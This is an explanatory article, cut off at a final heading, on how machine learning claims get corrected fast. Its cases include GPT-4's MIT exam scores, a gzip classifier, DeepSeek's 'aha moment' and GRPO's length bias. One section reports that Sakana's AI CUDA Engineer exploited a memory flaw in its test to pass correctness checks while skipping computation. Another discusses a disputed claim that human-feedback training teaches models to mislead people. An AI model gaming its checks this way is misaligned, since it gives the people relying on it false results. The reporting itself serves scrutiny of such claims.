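# Conditions that let machine learning claims be corrected within weeks

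## What is a fast correction in machine learning?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Its researchers publish papers faster than anyone can check them. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold rise in under ten years, according to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues for a conference track devoted to refutations. Many papers first appear as preprints, which researchers post publicly before or without peer review, and some of the claims in them are wrong.

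A correction is public evidence that a claim is false, overstated or insufficiently supported, whether or not the people who made the claim accept it. It is fast if it arrives within days or weeks. In June 2023, three undergraduates took one day to publish a case against the widely shared claim that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could score 100% on exam questions from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By contrast, a faulty formula in a 2020 OpenAI paper stood for more than three years, although readers could have tested it by hand.

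### What there is to check

A claim about a language model depends on the model's code, data and weights. The code is the program that trains the model and later runs it. The data includes the text the model learned from and the questions its makers tested it on. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a model as layers of connected nodes, with each weight setting the strength of one connection, and training as the repeated adjustment of those strengths when the model makes mistakes. Someone with the code and data but not the weights can in principle train the model again for roughly the original cost, which is now hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

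An artifact is anything released alongside a claim for others to inspect or run, such as code, data, weights, logs, model outputs or a proof. Makers can choose separately whether to release each one. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives the example of a developer who publishes the code for running a model but keeps the weights private. A checker can use code to trace how a reported number was produced, but needs the data to find out whether test questions leaked into the training text, and the weights to put new questions to exactly the same model years later.

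Outsiders can use a closed model only through its maker's service, or not at all. They send in text and get text back, and some companies also let customers retrain a model on the company's machines. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run, inspect and retrain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several grades between full secrecy and full openness, and lists among the dangers of open weights that nobody can recall them once they are released. That permanence is an advantage for checking claims. Frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, are mostly closed.

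Most claims about these systems rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, such as the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500. An accurate high score can still mislead, because the questions may have been in the model's training data or the tasks may be narrower than the ability people think they measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting difference between test results and practical usefulness the "evaluation gap". A correction can therefore dispute what people inferred from a score without disputing the score itself.

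A claim that a new method improves a model depends as much on the baseline as on the score with the method. The baseline is the score of the unmodified model, or of a simpler method, against which researchers measure the gain. Suppose a method takes a model from 50% to 65%, a reported gain of 15 points. If the unmodified model reaches 64% when prompted properly, the method has added one point.

Disputes over baselines have been especially common in reinforcement learning (RL), training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, then train it further with methods such as RL. In the version of RL most used for mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Much of the argument since 2025 has been about whether this teaches a model to reason or only brings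 out abilities the base model already had.

### Four different outcomes

People tend to say that a claim "was debunked" when quite different things have happened to it.

The simplest outcome is that a claim turns out to be false. OpenAI's 2020 paper on learning to summarize used a procedure called best-of-*n*, which draws *n* answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. The paper gave a formula, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, presented as exact, for how far this moves the model from its ordinary behavior. The distance is measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The formula fails for a model that gives the same answer every time. Choosing the best of four identical answers changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero, but the formula gives about 0.64. Schaeffer and colleagues recount that later papers showed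 the formula is only a loose upper bound. They know of nobody who has checked whether the results of studies that relied on it would change.

Other claims survive correction in a narrower form. Several papers, one of them in *Nature* in 2024, warned that generative models would degrade quickly as they trained on the output of earlier models. This does happen when each new model trains only on the previous generation's output, but critics found little or no degradation with a more realistic mixture of real and synthetic data. The original experiments were sound, but the forecast was too broad. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly narrowed the claim that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had discovered self-reflection through RL. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found a mistake in one of three estimates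 behind a well-known rule for matching a model's size to its training data, but the rule held, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed it.

Repeating a study does not always expose a claim that is too broad. Reproduction means rerunning the study with its authors' own code and data, and replication means rebuilding it independently to see whether the result appears again. Both would have succeeded for the degradation papers, provided the replicating team kept the unrealistic assumption. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted the word "refutations" in the name of their proposed track because results can be reproducible and technically correct but still be interpreted in a misleading way.

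A claim can also lose its support without anyone showing it to be false. In 2025 a paper at ICLR, another large annual conference, argued that RL from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, can unintentionally train models to mislead them. A year later Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They repaired one of the experiments and found no evidence in it for the original claim. Models trained this way might still learn to mislead people, and a better experiment might show it. Similarly, the critique of several popular RL papers by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu showed that the reported baselines were too low to tell how much the new methods had added. Finding a flaw in the evidence usually takes less work than establishing the opposite conclusion, so many of the fastest corrections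 will probably be of this kind. Readers who treat them as refutations conclude more than the critics have shown.

Claims that were true of old models but not of new ones should be counted separately from corrections, since nobody had to find a mistake. Counting them as corrections would make the field look better at catching errors than it is. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can’t Reason*, tested GPT-4 on 21 problems and argued that it could not reason. A later model's success on the same problems would not be evidence against that conclusion about GPT-4, though it would be evidence against extending the conclusion to language models in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 on evidence from before December 2025, listed mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. That statement was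 out of date by October 6, when, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI was posting 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 research problems.

### Five steps from claim to correction

To correct a claim, someone has to notice a reason for doubt, obtain the artifacts, run a check and publish the result. Then other people have to believe it. The three MIT undergraduates, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, recorded unusually exactly how long this took them. They came across the exam paper on the morning of Friday, June 16, 2023, as it spread on Twitter. They doubted its methods within an hour and suspected the dataset within two. Their public announcement, which the news site Wccftech reproduced, is dated June 17. Three MIT professors issued a statement about the paper on June 24, so the wait for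 a response from senior people at the university was several times as long as all the earlier steps combined.

The time a correction takes is the sum of its steps, so speeding up one step helps only if that step was taking much of the time. It took years for someone to doubt the KL formula. Checking it took a few lines of algebra and required no artifact other than the formula itself, so an instant check would have saved almost no time.

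Other corrections stalled elsewhere:

- **Obtaining the artifacts.** Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the measurements they wanted to test, and recovered them from a published figure.
- **Running the check.** Liu and colleagues got their main result by questioning base models that they had not trained at all, whereas one of their full training runs needed about 14 days on their single server.
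- **Publishing.** Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten only a badly tuned competitor. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper on the matter and left the finding on Twitter.

Belief is the hardest step in a correction to put a date on. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but until Raff and Farris assembled the story in 2023, a reader had to piece it together from comments scattered across the internet. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers behind a flawed paper can dismiss a critical blog post until attention moves on, because the paper has passed peer review and the post has not. Some slowness in believing a critic is reasonable, though, since they also concede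 that unvetted accusations are made against researchers whose work is sound.

Each condition that favors fast correction speeds up particular steps, but none ensures that people will believe the result. Public code and data cut the time needed to obtain artifacts. Open weights do too, and if the model is small, they let critics run the check with little compute. Preprints, forums and social media put a claim in front of more people who might notice a problem, and they let a critic publish the same day. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps with little human direction, mainly shorten the check.

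### Where the clock starts

Measuring how long a correction took also requires choosing a first day, and the choice can change the result by months. *Less is More* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), posted on December 19, 2022, describes a method that sorts texts by topic using gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. The conference version, *“Low-Resource” Text Classification* (2023), appeared the following July with the claim that the method outperformed BERT, a well-known neural network, on five datasets. On July 13, several links to the work appeared on the technology forum Hacker News. By July 17, the forum also had a post by Ken Schutte, who had found an error in how the released code counted correct answers. That is 210 days after the first posting and four days after the links appeared.

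The time to correction can reasonably be counted from when a claim is first posted or from when it first gets attention. Counting from the first posting measures how long the error could have misled someone. Counting from first attention measures how well scrutiny works once people are looking, which is more useful for comparing conditions such as open code. However, it also makes the field look better at correcting errors than it is, because it leaves out wrong claims that never become popular.

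In the table below, each interval ends when the correction became public, because people accept a correction at different times. Some intervals therefore overstate how long the work took. For example, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) is dated by its publication in a journal, so its interval includes whatever time peer review took. Intervals are approximate where only the month or year of the claim is available. These episodes all drew enough notice to leave a dated record, so they show the range of delays but not how common each one is.

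| Claim | Date of claim | Correction | Artifact used | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 scores 100% on MIT exam questions | June 16, 2023 (attention) | Chowdhuri and colleagues, June 17, 2023 | Test questions | 1 |
| Results in three AI-written mathematics manuscripts | October 6, 2026 | OpenAI, October 7, 2026 | The manuscripts | 1 |
| Gzip method outperforms BERT | December 19, 2022 (first posting); July 13, 2023 (attention) | Ken Schutte, July 17, 2023 | Code | 210; 4 |
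| RL produces an "aha moment" | January 2025 | Liu and colleagues, February 7, 2025 | Weights of base models | 7 to 37 |
| Human feedback trains models to mislead | ICLR 2025 | Chandna and colleagues, ICLR 2026 | Code | About 365 |
| GPT-4's bar exam ranking | March 2023 | Martínez, March 30, 2024 | None; public exam statistics | About 380 |
| One of three Chinchilla estimates | March 2022 | Besiroglu and colleagues, April 2024 | Data read off a figure | About 750 |
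| KL formula for best-of-*n* | 2020 | Later theory papers, from 2024 | The formula | Over 1,000 |

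## How do released code and data expose errors?

Ken Schutte overturned the claim that gzip could outperform BERT after he found an error in the part of the released code that counted correct answers. The 14-line program printed in the paper omits that step, so even a careful reader of the paper alone would have missed the error.

### The gzip method and its score

Gzip makes a file smaller by replacing repeated strings with short pointers to earlier copies. Two similar texts share many strings, so compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. Jiang and colleagues gave the example of a news sentence about a 12-gram flying robot from Japan. Adding a sentence about another tiny flying robot costs fewer bytes than adding one about Michael Phelps winning a gold medal. They turned this into a distance between two texts, *x* and *y*:

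NCD(*x*, *y*) = (C(*xy*) − min{C(*x*), C(*y*)}) / max{C(*x*), C(*y*)}

C is the compressed length, and *xy* is the two texts joined. The distance is close to 0 for near-identical texts and close to 1 for texts with nothing in common. To sort a new text by topic, the method measures its distance to every labeled text in the training data and picks the most common topic among the *k* closest. It needs no training or special hardware. BERT has 109 million learned parameters, so a win over it was surprising.

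The paper mostly used *k* = 2, which is an odd choice, as Schutte pointed out. The second neighbor matters only when it disagrees with the first, and the vote is then tied, so its effect on the score depends entirely on how ties are broken. The released code counted a tie as correct if either label matched the true one. Someone using the method on new texts could not do this, because they would not know the true label.

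Suppose the two neighbors agree on 60% of the test texts and are right about 90% of those, or 54% of all texts. They disagree on the other 40%, and one of the two labels is right in 80% of those cases, or 32% of all texts. The flawed count includes all of that 32% as correct, for a score of 86%. Breaking ties at random gets half of it right, for a score of 70%.

The effect on real data was smaller but still large. AG News, one of the paper's datasets, has 7,600 test headlines. The two neighbors agreed on the right label for 6,003 headlines and disagreed on 1,253. In 1,117 of the disagreements, one neighbor had the right label. Counting all 1,117 as correct gives the published accuracy of 93.7%, while counting half of them gives 86.3%.

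Schutte then rewrote the program and published it as *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*, with new scores for all 12 datasets. *“Low-Resource” Text Classification* made its boldest claim about five datasets unlike anything in BERT's training text, four of them in languages with few digital resources. The table compares the paper's scores with those Schutte got using only the single nearest neighbor, which leaves no ties to break.

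| Dataset | BERT | Gzip, as published | Gzip, nearest neighbor only | Distinct test texts also in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 83.8% | 89.1% | 83.5% | 23.8% |
| Kirundi news | 87.9% | 90.5% | 85.8% | 90.4% |
| Filipino texts on dengue fever | 97.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Swahili news | 89.7% | 92.7% | 85.0% | 0.5% |
| Sogou news (Chinese in Latin script) | 95.2% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 0% |

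Gzip falls behind BERT on four of the five, though on the Kinyarwanda and Sogou datasets the difference is too small to matter.

### Faults in the data

The last column of the table comes from a separate problem, which Schutte described in a second post. All the Filipino test texts were also in the training data, so the method only had to find the copy. The paper lists 4,015 training texts and 500 test texts for this dataset, but the code loaded 4,015 of each.

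The error was in the script that loads the dataset, not in the gzip paper's own code. After selfhwa, in *Test data split maybe wrong?*, reported the problem to the site that hosted the dataset, other users found the bug and a maintainer fixed it. Anyone else who had used that script would have had the same meaningless test, but the gzip paper happened to be the one people were checking.

The overlap between training and test texts in the Kirundi and Kinyarwanda data is less decisive, because BERT trained on the same duplicated texts and may have benefited too. But it makes both methods' scores poor measures of how they would handle new articles. Nine in ten distinct Kirundi test texts had a copy in the training data, yet gzip reached only 85.8%, presumably because some copies had different labels.

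### Bug or choice?

Zhiying Jiang, the paper's lead author, replied on the code's public discussion page and defended the scoring method. The code could break ties at random, but the published results did not use that option. Sebastian Ruder's newsletter *Flashier Attention, Gzip Classifiers* (2023) describes the published number as an "oracle" top-2 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if either of the method's two guesses is right. That is a legitimate measure, but BERT and the other baselines had only one guess, so the comparison was unfair whether or not the code had a bug.

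Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, asked whether compression did anything that a simpler method could not. Working on a laptop, Opitz replaced the compression distance with one based on shared words, calculated as 1 minus the fraction of the two texts' distinct words that appear in both, ignoring words of three letters or fewer. Opitz also derived a fair score for *k* = 2 with random tie-breaking, which is the average of the score with every winnable tie counted as right and the score with every such tie counted as wrong. In the example above, the average of 86% and 54% is 70%.

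Under this rule, gzip's average over seven datasets fell from 82.0% to 73.0%. Word overlap scored 74.4%, a standard classifier trained on word counts scored 87.8%, and BERT scored 88.1%. On a large dataset with 100 labeled examples per category, gzip took almost 16 hours to process the test texts, while word overlap took about five minutes.

Jiang and colleagues also claimed that gzip beats BERT when there are very few labeled examples, and this claim held up better. With five examples per category, Opitz still found gzip ahead on Kinyarwanda news, by 34.0% to 24.0%, but behind on Kirundi. Gzip was slightly ahead on Swahili, though that lead is well within the margin of error on BERT's score. The word-count classifier beat both methods on all three datasets, so there was little practical reason to choose gzip even where it beat BERT.

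### What the code added

The preprint of December 2022 already contained the inflated scores, along with a short program meant to show how simple the method was. A skeptic who ran that program on R8, a small set of news stories, would have gotten about 88.9%, well below the published 95.4%. But this mismatch alone makes a weak case, because the authors can reasonably reply that the critic may have prepared the data differently or made a mistake. With the real code, Schutte could reproduce the published numbers, point to the lines responsible and show how the scores changed without them.

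Neither the abstract nor the main text of the preprint links to any code, but the abstract of the conference version does. The conference ran from July 9 to 14, 2023, and the paper drew wide attention that same week. Opitz notes that the code's page collected more than 1,500 "stars", GitHub's version of bookmarks, in only a few days. Because most readers got the code at about the same time as the paper became popular, we can't tell from this case how fast a correction would have come with only the code or only the attention. Ruder writes that the follow-up work was "mainly possible because the authors released" the code. That seems right, but the attention probably better explains why the correction came in July rather than a year later.

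Checking was also cheap. Schutte's program runs the whole Kirundi test in about a minute on a laptop.

### GPT-4 and the MIT exams

A month before the gzip case, released test questions exposed errors in a paper, as released code did in that case. In *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,550 questions, counting each part separately, from 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They reported that GPT-4 achieved a "perfect solve rate" on a random test set of 288. They kept the full collection private, partly because instructors wanted to reuse the questions and partly to keep future models from training on them, but the 288 test questions became public.

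Some of the problems were visible in the paper itself. GPT-4 first answered each question without help, and a second GPT-4 call, given the official solution, graded the answer from 0 to 5. Any question that scored below 5 was retried with other prompting methods until it received full marks. Repeated attempts like these raise the score even without any knowledge of the subject. Someone guessing at random on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 25% chance of being right in one attempt and a 76% chance of being right at least once in five. The grader's mistakes also raise the score, because a wrong answer marked right is kept, while a right answer marked wrong is retried.

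Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, the three students introduced earlier, found at least ten questions that nobody could answer from the information given. One asked for the delay of a circuit that the student was supposed to have designed in an earlier part of the question, but that part was missing. GPT-4 had full marks on all of them, which is good evidence that the grading was faulty.

The students also found that the prompts could leak answers. One of the methods showed GPT-4 the three most similar items in the collection, with their solutions. This common technique is usually harmless. But the 4,550 items were parts of only 1,679 questions, and each part included the introduction to its whole question. The most similar item was therefore often nearly the same problem, and its solution could contain the answer.

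In a later update, Chowdhuri and colleagues reported putting 96 of the questions to GPT-4 again, with one attempt each and no examples. GPT-4 got about 58% right and 32% wrong. The 58% is sometimes mistaken for the true score, but it covers only a third of the test set and leaves out every technique the paper was meant to evaluate. The grading was also unfinished, and volunteers did some of it. The students released their code and a grading spreadsheet that anyone could comment on, so others could check their correction too.

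The three professors who issued the statement of June 24, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, were among the paper's 15 authors. According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarizes a report in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, some of the authors had not expected the preprint to go online. Solar-Lezama also said that instructors had never given permission for the use of their course materials, although a colleague had given assurances that they had. The case is awkward for open data because the authors may have had no right to publish the questions that exposed the error.

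### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

People had designed the faulty scoring in both of those cases, but in February 2025 an AI system found a fault in its own test and exploited it. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced the "AI CUDA Engineer" on February 20. The system used language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on Nvidia chips. Over many rounds, it kept the fastest kernels and prompted the models to improve them. Sakana reported that the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software, and released thousands of the kernels.

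Outsiders began running the kernels at once. The X user main_horse found that one with an advertised speedup of about 150 times was actually about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana published a postmortem on February 21, one day after the announcement. As TechCrunch reported in *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025), the company said that the system had found a way to "cheat" and promised to revise its claims. The main fault was in how the evaluation handled memory. A kernel could run faster by skipping part of the calculation and still pass the correctness check, because the memory set aside for its output could still hold the right answer from the reference program.

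This could happen without anyone at Sakana intending it or making an unusual mistake. A search that keeps whatever scores best will tend to find errors in the scoring, since exploiting an error is often easier than improving the product. The more candidates the search tries, the less a record score shows about real improvement until someone inspects the winner. Sakana's description of its method would not have been enough to expose the problem, but the released kernels were, because anyone with a suitable chip could time them independently.

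### Does sharing code help in general?

These cases became famous because the checks succeeded, so we can't tell from them how much sharing usually helps. To find out, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) set out to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies, using the original materials wherever they were available. They presented the results at the AAAI conference in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. (They call this replication, though running the original code is reproduction in the sense used here.) They dropped eight studies because they could not practically get the data or hardware needed. Of the other 22, they fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five.

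Gundersen and colleagues reproduced at least part of the result for 86% of the studies that had released both code and data, against 33% of those that had released only data. With 22 studies in total, those percentages must be six out of seven and five out of fifteen. If releasing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Researchers who release code may also be more careful in the first place. The finding is plausible and fits the cases above, but the sample is too small to show how large the benefit is.

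Gundersen and colleagues were surprised that the quality of the code's documentation did not seem to matter. Code that was poorly explained, partly missing or not labeled by version was still good enough. One likely reason is that a program contains its own settings. A paper might not mention how it broke ties, but a patient reader can find out from the code. The sample may also explain some of it, because only one of the seven studies that shared both code and data failed, which left very little for documentation to explain. Poor documentation of the data, however, was associated with failure. Data contains no comparable record of how someone selected or divided it, and a description can be far from accurate, as with the 500 Filipino test texts that turned out to be 4,015.

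### What code cannot reveal

The gzip paper would have received full marks on the AAAI test, since anyone who ran its code got the published scores. A project that automatically reran thousands of papers and compared the outputs would have passed it too.

Code also shows only the experiment that researchers chose to release. It doesn't usually record how many versions they tried before one worked, or which datasets they left out. If they spent a month tuning their own method and an afternoon on the baseline, the final settings of both may look equally reasonable. Logs of every run would help, but researchers rarely publish them. When the code queries a closed model, as in the MIT study, readers can't inspect how the model produces its answers. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether GPT-4's training data included those exam questions.

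Finally, released code and data expose errors only if someone examines them. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues reported in the human-feedback code took about a year to come to light. Reading another team's research code is slow, and most released code has probably never had a critical reader. Until recently, a paper's code mostly got a close reading only if the paper had become famous or had irritated someone able to check it. Coding agents that can audit a repository may make close readings more common.

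## What do open weights and small models make possible?

Released code helps less when a critic wants to try something the authors did not, such as questioning a model as it was before they trained it, because that requires the model's weights. In early 2025, the weights of every model that mattered to one famous claim about machine reasoning were free to download, and critics narrowed the claim within weeks.

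### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it made by applying RL directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek skipped the usual first step of showing the base model many worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a reward with only two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer.

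The paper showed an intermediate version of the model stopping partway through an algebra problem to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then starting over. DeepSeek's researchers took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives will learn to check its own work without being taught. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) quotes the original version of the paper as attributing reflection and similar habits to the model's "interaction with the reinforcement learning environment".

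Confirmation seemed to come within days. On January 25, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported the same moment in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with about a hundredth as many parameters as DeepSeek's. They trained it on only 8,000 problems, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. Other teams saw reflection appear in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

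If a model reflects after RL training, that is evidence that RL created the behavior only if the model didn't reflect before. Liu and colleagues checked for reflection before RL in the study they published on February 7.

### Questioning the untrained models

The researchers gave six base models the same 500 problems from the MATH collection. Each model answered every problem eight times at each of ten temperatures, the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is, for a total of 40,000 answers per model. The researchers searched these answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's think again", but left out "wait" because a model can produce it without reconsidering anything.

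Five of the six models already used such phrases, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B used none. Reflection was most frequent in the Qwen models and increased with temperature. The wording also varied by model family. Qwen models wrote "rethink" where DeepSeek-Math, an older and much smaller DeepSeek model, wrote "let's try again". Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from each model's training text.

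For one check, Liu and colleagues used only the example problem that Zeng and colleagues had used to illustrate the aha moment. They gave it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any RL training, and the model still corrected itself.

But the reflections often didn't help. Some confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one, while others replaced a right answer with a wrong one or repeated themselves without reaching an answer. In the smallest Qwen model, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong answers. Reflection may not have caused the errors, since hard problems probably lead to both more reflection and more mistakes, but counting such phrases is a poor way to measure reasoning ability.

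### Why answers shrink and then grow

In the small replications, answers usually became shorter at first and then lengthened. Many people took this turning point for the aha moment. Liu and colleagues found a less exciting explanation by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining a few numbers to reach a target. For example, (5 − 3) × 8 is a solution when the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 16.

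The scoring program gave 0 if it could not find an answer in the required format, 0.1 for a properly formatted wrong answer, and 1 for a right one. The base model often rambled until it ran out of space, which earned 0. The easiest improvement was to stop in time and format the answer, so training first reduced these long failures and the average length fell. After about 88 steps, there was little left to gain that way. The model could still raise its score from 0.1 to 1 by trying more combinations before choosing one, which took more text, so the answers grew longer again. Some of the added text was useful, and some was more of the empty reflection that the base model already produced.

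Countdown favors this explanation, because solving it nearly always means trying again. But a second experiment, on ordinary mathematics problems, also gave evidence against treating longer answers as a sign of reflection. Answers got shorter for about 1,700 updates and then longer, while the number of reflective phrases rose and fell without matching those changes.

Guo and colleagues reported that R1-Zero's answers lengthened steadily, so the early dip seems specific to the small replications. Zeng and colleagues attributed the dip in their replication to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to answer in both prose and code, which RL made less common.

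### Testing the model DeepSeek started from

None of the six models in the February study was DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek's claim was about. Qwen models might reflect before RL while DeepSeek's did not, so the original claim could still have been right.

DeepSeek-V3-Base's weights were public, but at one byte each its 685 billion parameters fill 685 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips. On March 21, six weeks after the first study, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that they had run the model on 500 MATH problems, using the prompt format from R1-Zero's training. It reflected as well. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "*awkward silence*" and then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

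A defender of the original claim could reply that companies sometimes mix chatbot conversations into a base model's training text, so a "base" model may already have had some of the later training. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this objection by giving each model questions with no formatting and counting how often it answered instead of just continuing the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of all the models they tested, as one would expect of a model that had learned only to predict text.

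They also improved their measurements. A search for phrases had flagged the instruction "increase *k* and check again", which is a step in a procedure rather than a second thought, so they now counted a reflection only if another language model, GPT-4o-mini, also judged it to be one. They also searched for more phrases and found that Llama models often wrote "think again", which the February search had not found in Llama-3.1-8B. The March paper therefore says that "nearly all" base models show the behavior.

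None of this explains where base models get their reflective habits. In a later revision of DeepSeek's paper, Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from web pages and e-books that included a large amount of mathematical reasoning, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It may have learned some of its reflective habits from those answers. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* gave models a line of reasoning with a mistake in it and measured whether they could still solve the problem. It repeated the test at different points in pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, and found that the ability was already developing then.

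### A bias toward long wrong answers

The March paper's other finding concerned the training method. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works by comparing a model's answers with one another. The model answers the same question several times (16 times in R1-Zero's case), and a program gives each answer a reward *r*. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

A = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

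Training makes the tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer more likely if the answer has a positive advantage and less likely if its advantage is negative. The standard GRPO formula also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, which causes the problem.

Take a group of four answers, two right and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Suppose one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000:

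| Wrong answer | Advantage | Penalty per token with GRPO | Penalty per token without the two divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 tokens | −1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

When one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, GRPO discourages each token of the longer one only a tenth as strongly. Training therefore favors longer answers among the wrong ones and, for the same reason, shorter answers among the right ones. As a result, a model that gets many questions wrong can produce longer and longer answers without reasoning any better.

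Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by length. It also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. The last column of the table shows the result. Only comparisons within a column matter, because multiplying a whole column by a constant has the same effect as changing the size of the training steps.

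Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's length bias. Answers grew longer under both methods while rewards were rising, so the bias did not cause all of the growth. After rewards leveled off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO, with no loss of accuracy.

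Some of the replications had used an older method, PPO, whose formula contains no division by length. But Liu and colleagues read five popular open-source programs for PPO and found that all five divided by length anyway, including the code Zeng and colleagues had released with their replication. Several groups had seen answers lengthen and treated this as independent confirmation of DeepSeek's result, but their programs shared the same error.

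DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights but not its training code, so how much the bias contributed to R1-Zero itself is unknown. The limit on answer length also mattered. Guo and colleagues report that answer length and accuracy both jumped when they doubled the limit at training step 8,200 of 10,400.

### What survived

DeepSeek's main result held up. RL with only a simple automatic reward had made the model far better at math, and when Liu and colleagues ran both models on the same problems, R1-Zero solved most of those that DeepSeek-V3-Base had gotten wrong. R1-Zero also reflected more often. But the claim that reflection first emerged during RL was wrong, because the base model already did it. RL had made the habit stronger and more useful, which is a smaller discovery than a model developing it on its own.

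The revised DeepSeek paper moves some way toward this view. It now states that the base model can generate plausible solutions and that RL can pick out and reinforce the good ones. But the abstract still describes advanced reasoning patterns as emergent, and the revision adds new evidence for that. Guo and colleagues counted ten reflective words during training and found a five- to sevenfold rise. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became common after step 8,000.

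This evidence is weaker than it looks. The ten words include "but" and "however", which appear more times in a longer text, and Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct answers were about eight times as long as the base model's. If the count is a raw total, length alone could explain the rise. The surge in "wait" also began near the step where DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

It is still unclear how much reflection helps. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, drew 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections in several reasoning models left the answer unchanged. Yet in the same study, smaller models became more accurate when they were trained on worked solutions that contained more reflections.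 Reflective text may be good to learn from even if it rarely corrects the answer in which it appears. In March 2026 a team at Alibaba described an "Oops moment", the opposite of an aha moment. In their own reproduction with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model would reach the right answer, start to double-check it, and change it to a wrong one. Liu and colleagues had listed the same behavior among their four types of reflection a year earlier.

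### A few hundred dollars

Sampling from a small base model costs very little because it involves no training. Retraining one has become cheap as well. Liu and colleagues used their corrected method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024 (13 of 30 problems) in 27 hours on eight A100 chips, or 216 GPU-hours. In late November 2026, Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, listed hourly prices for the 40-gigabyte A100 of $0.59 at the cheapest provider, $1.99 at Lambda and $3.67 at Google Cloud. At those rates the run would cost about $127, $430 or $793, and it would cost more on the larger version of the chip.

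R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU-hours on a newer chip, nearly 470 times as many.

The price of one successful run excludes the failed runs and the cost of running DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the central test required. Even so, a graduate student could pay for a run like this without asking anyone's permission. When many people can afford to check a claim, it is much more likely that one of them will doubt it and test it. Cheap experiments also make weak confirmations easier to produce, as the January replications showed.

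### When everyone tests the same family

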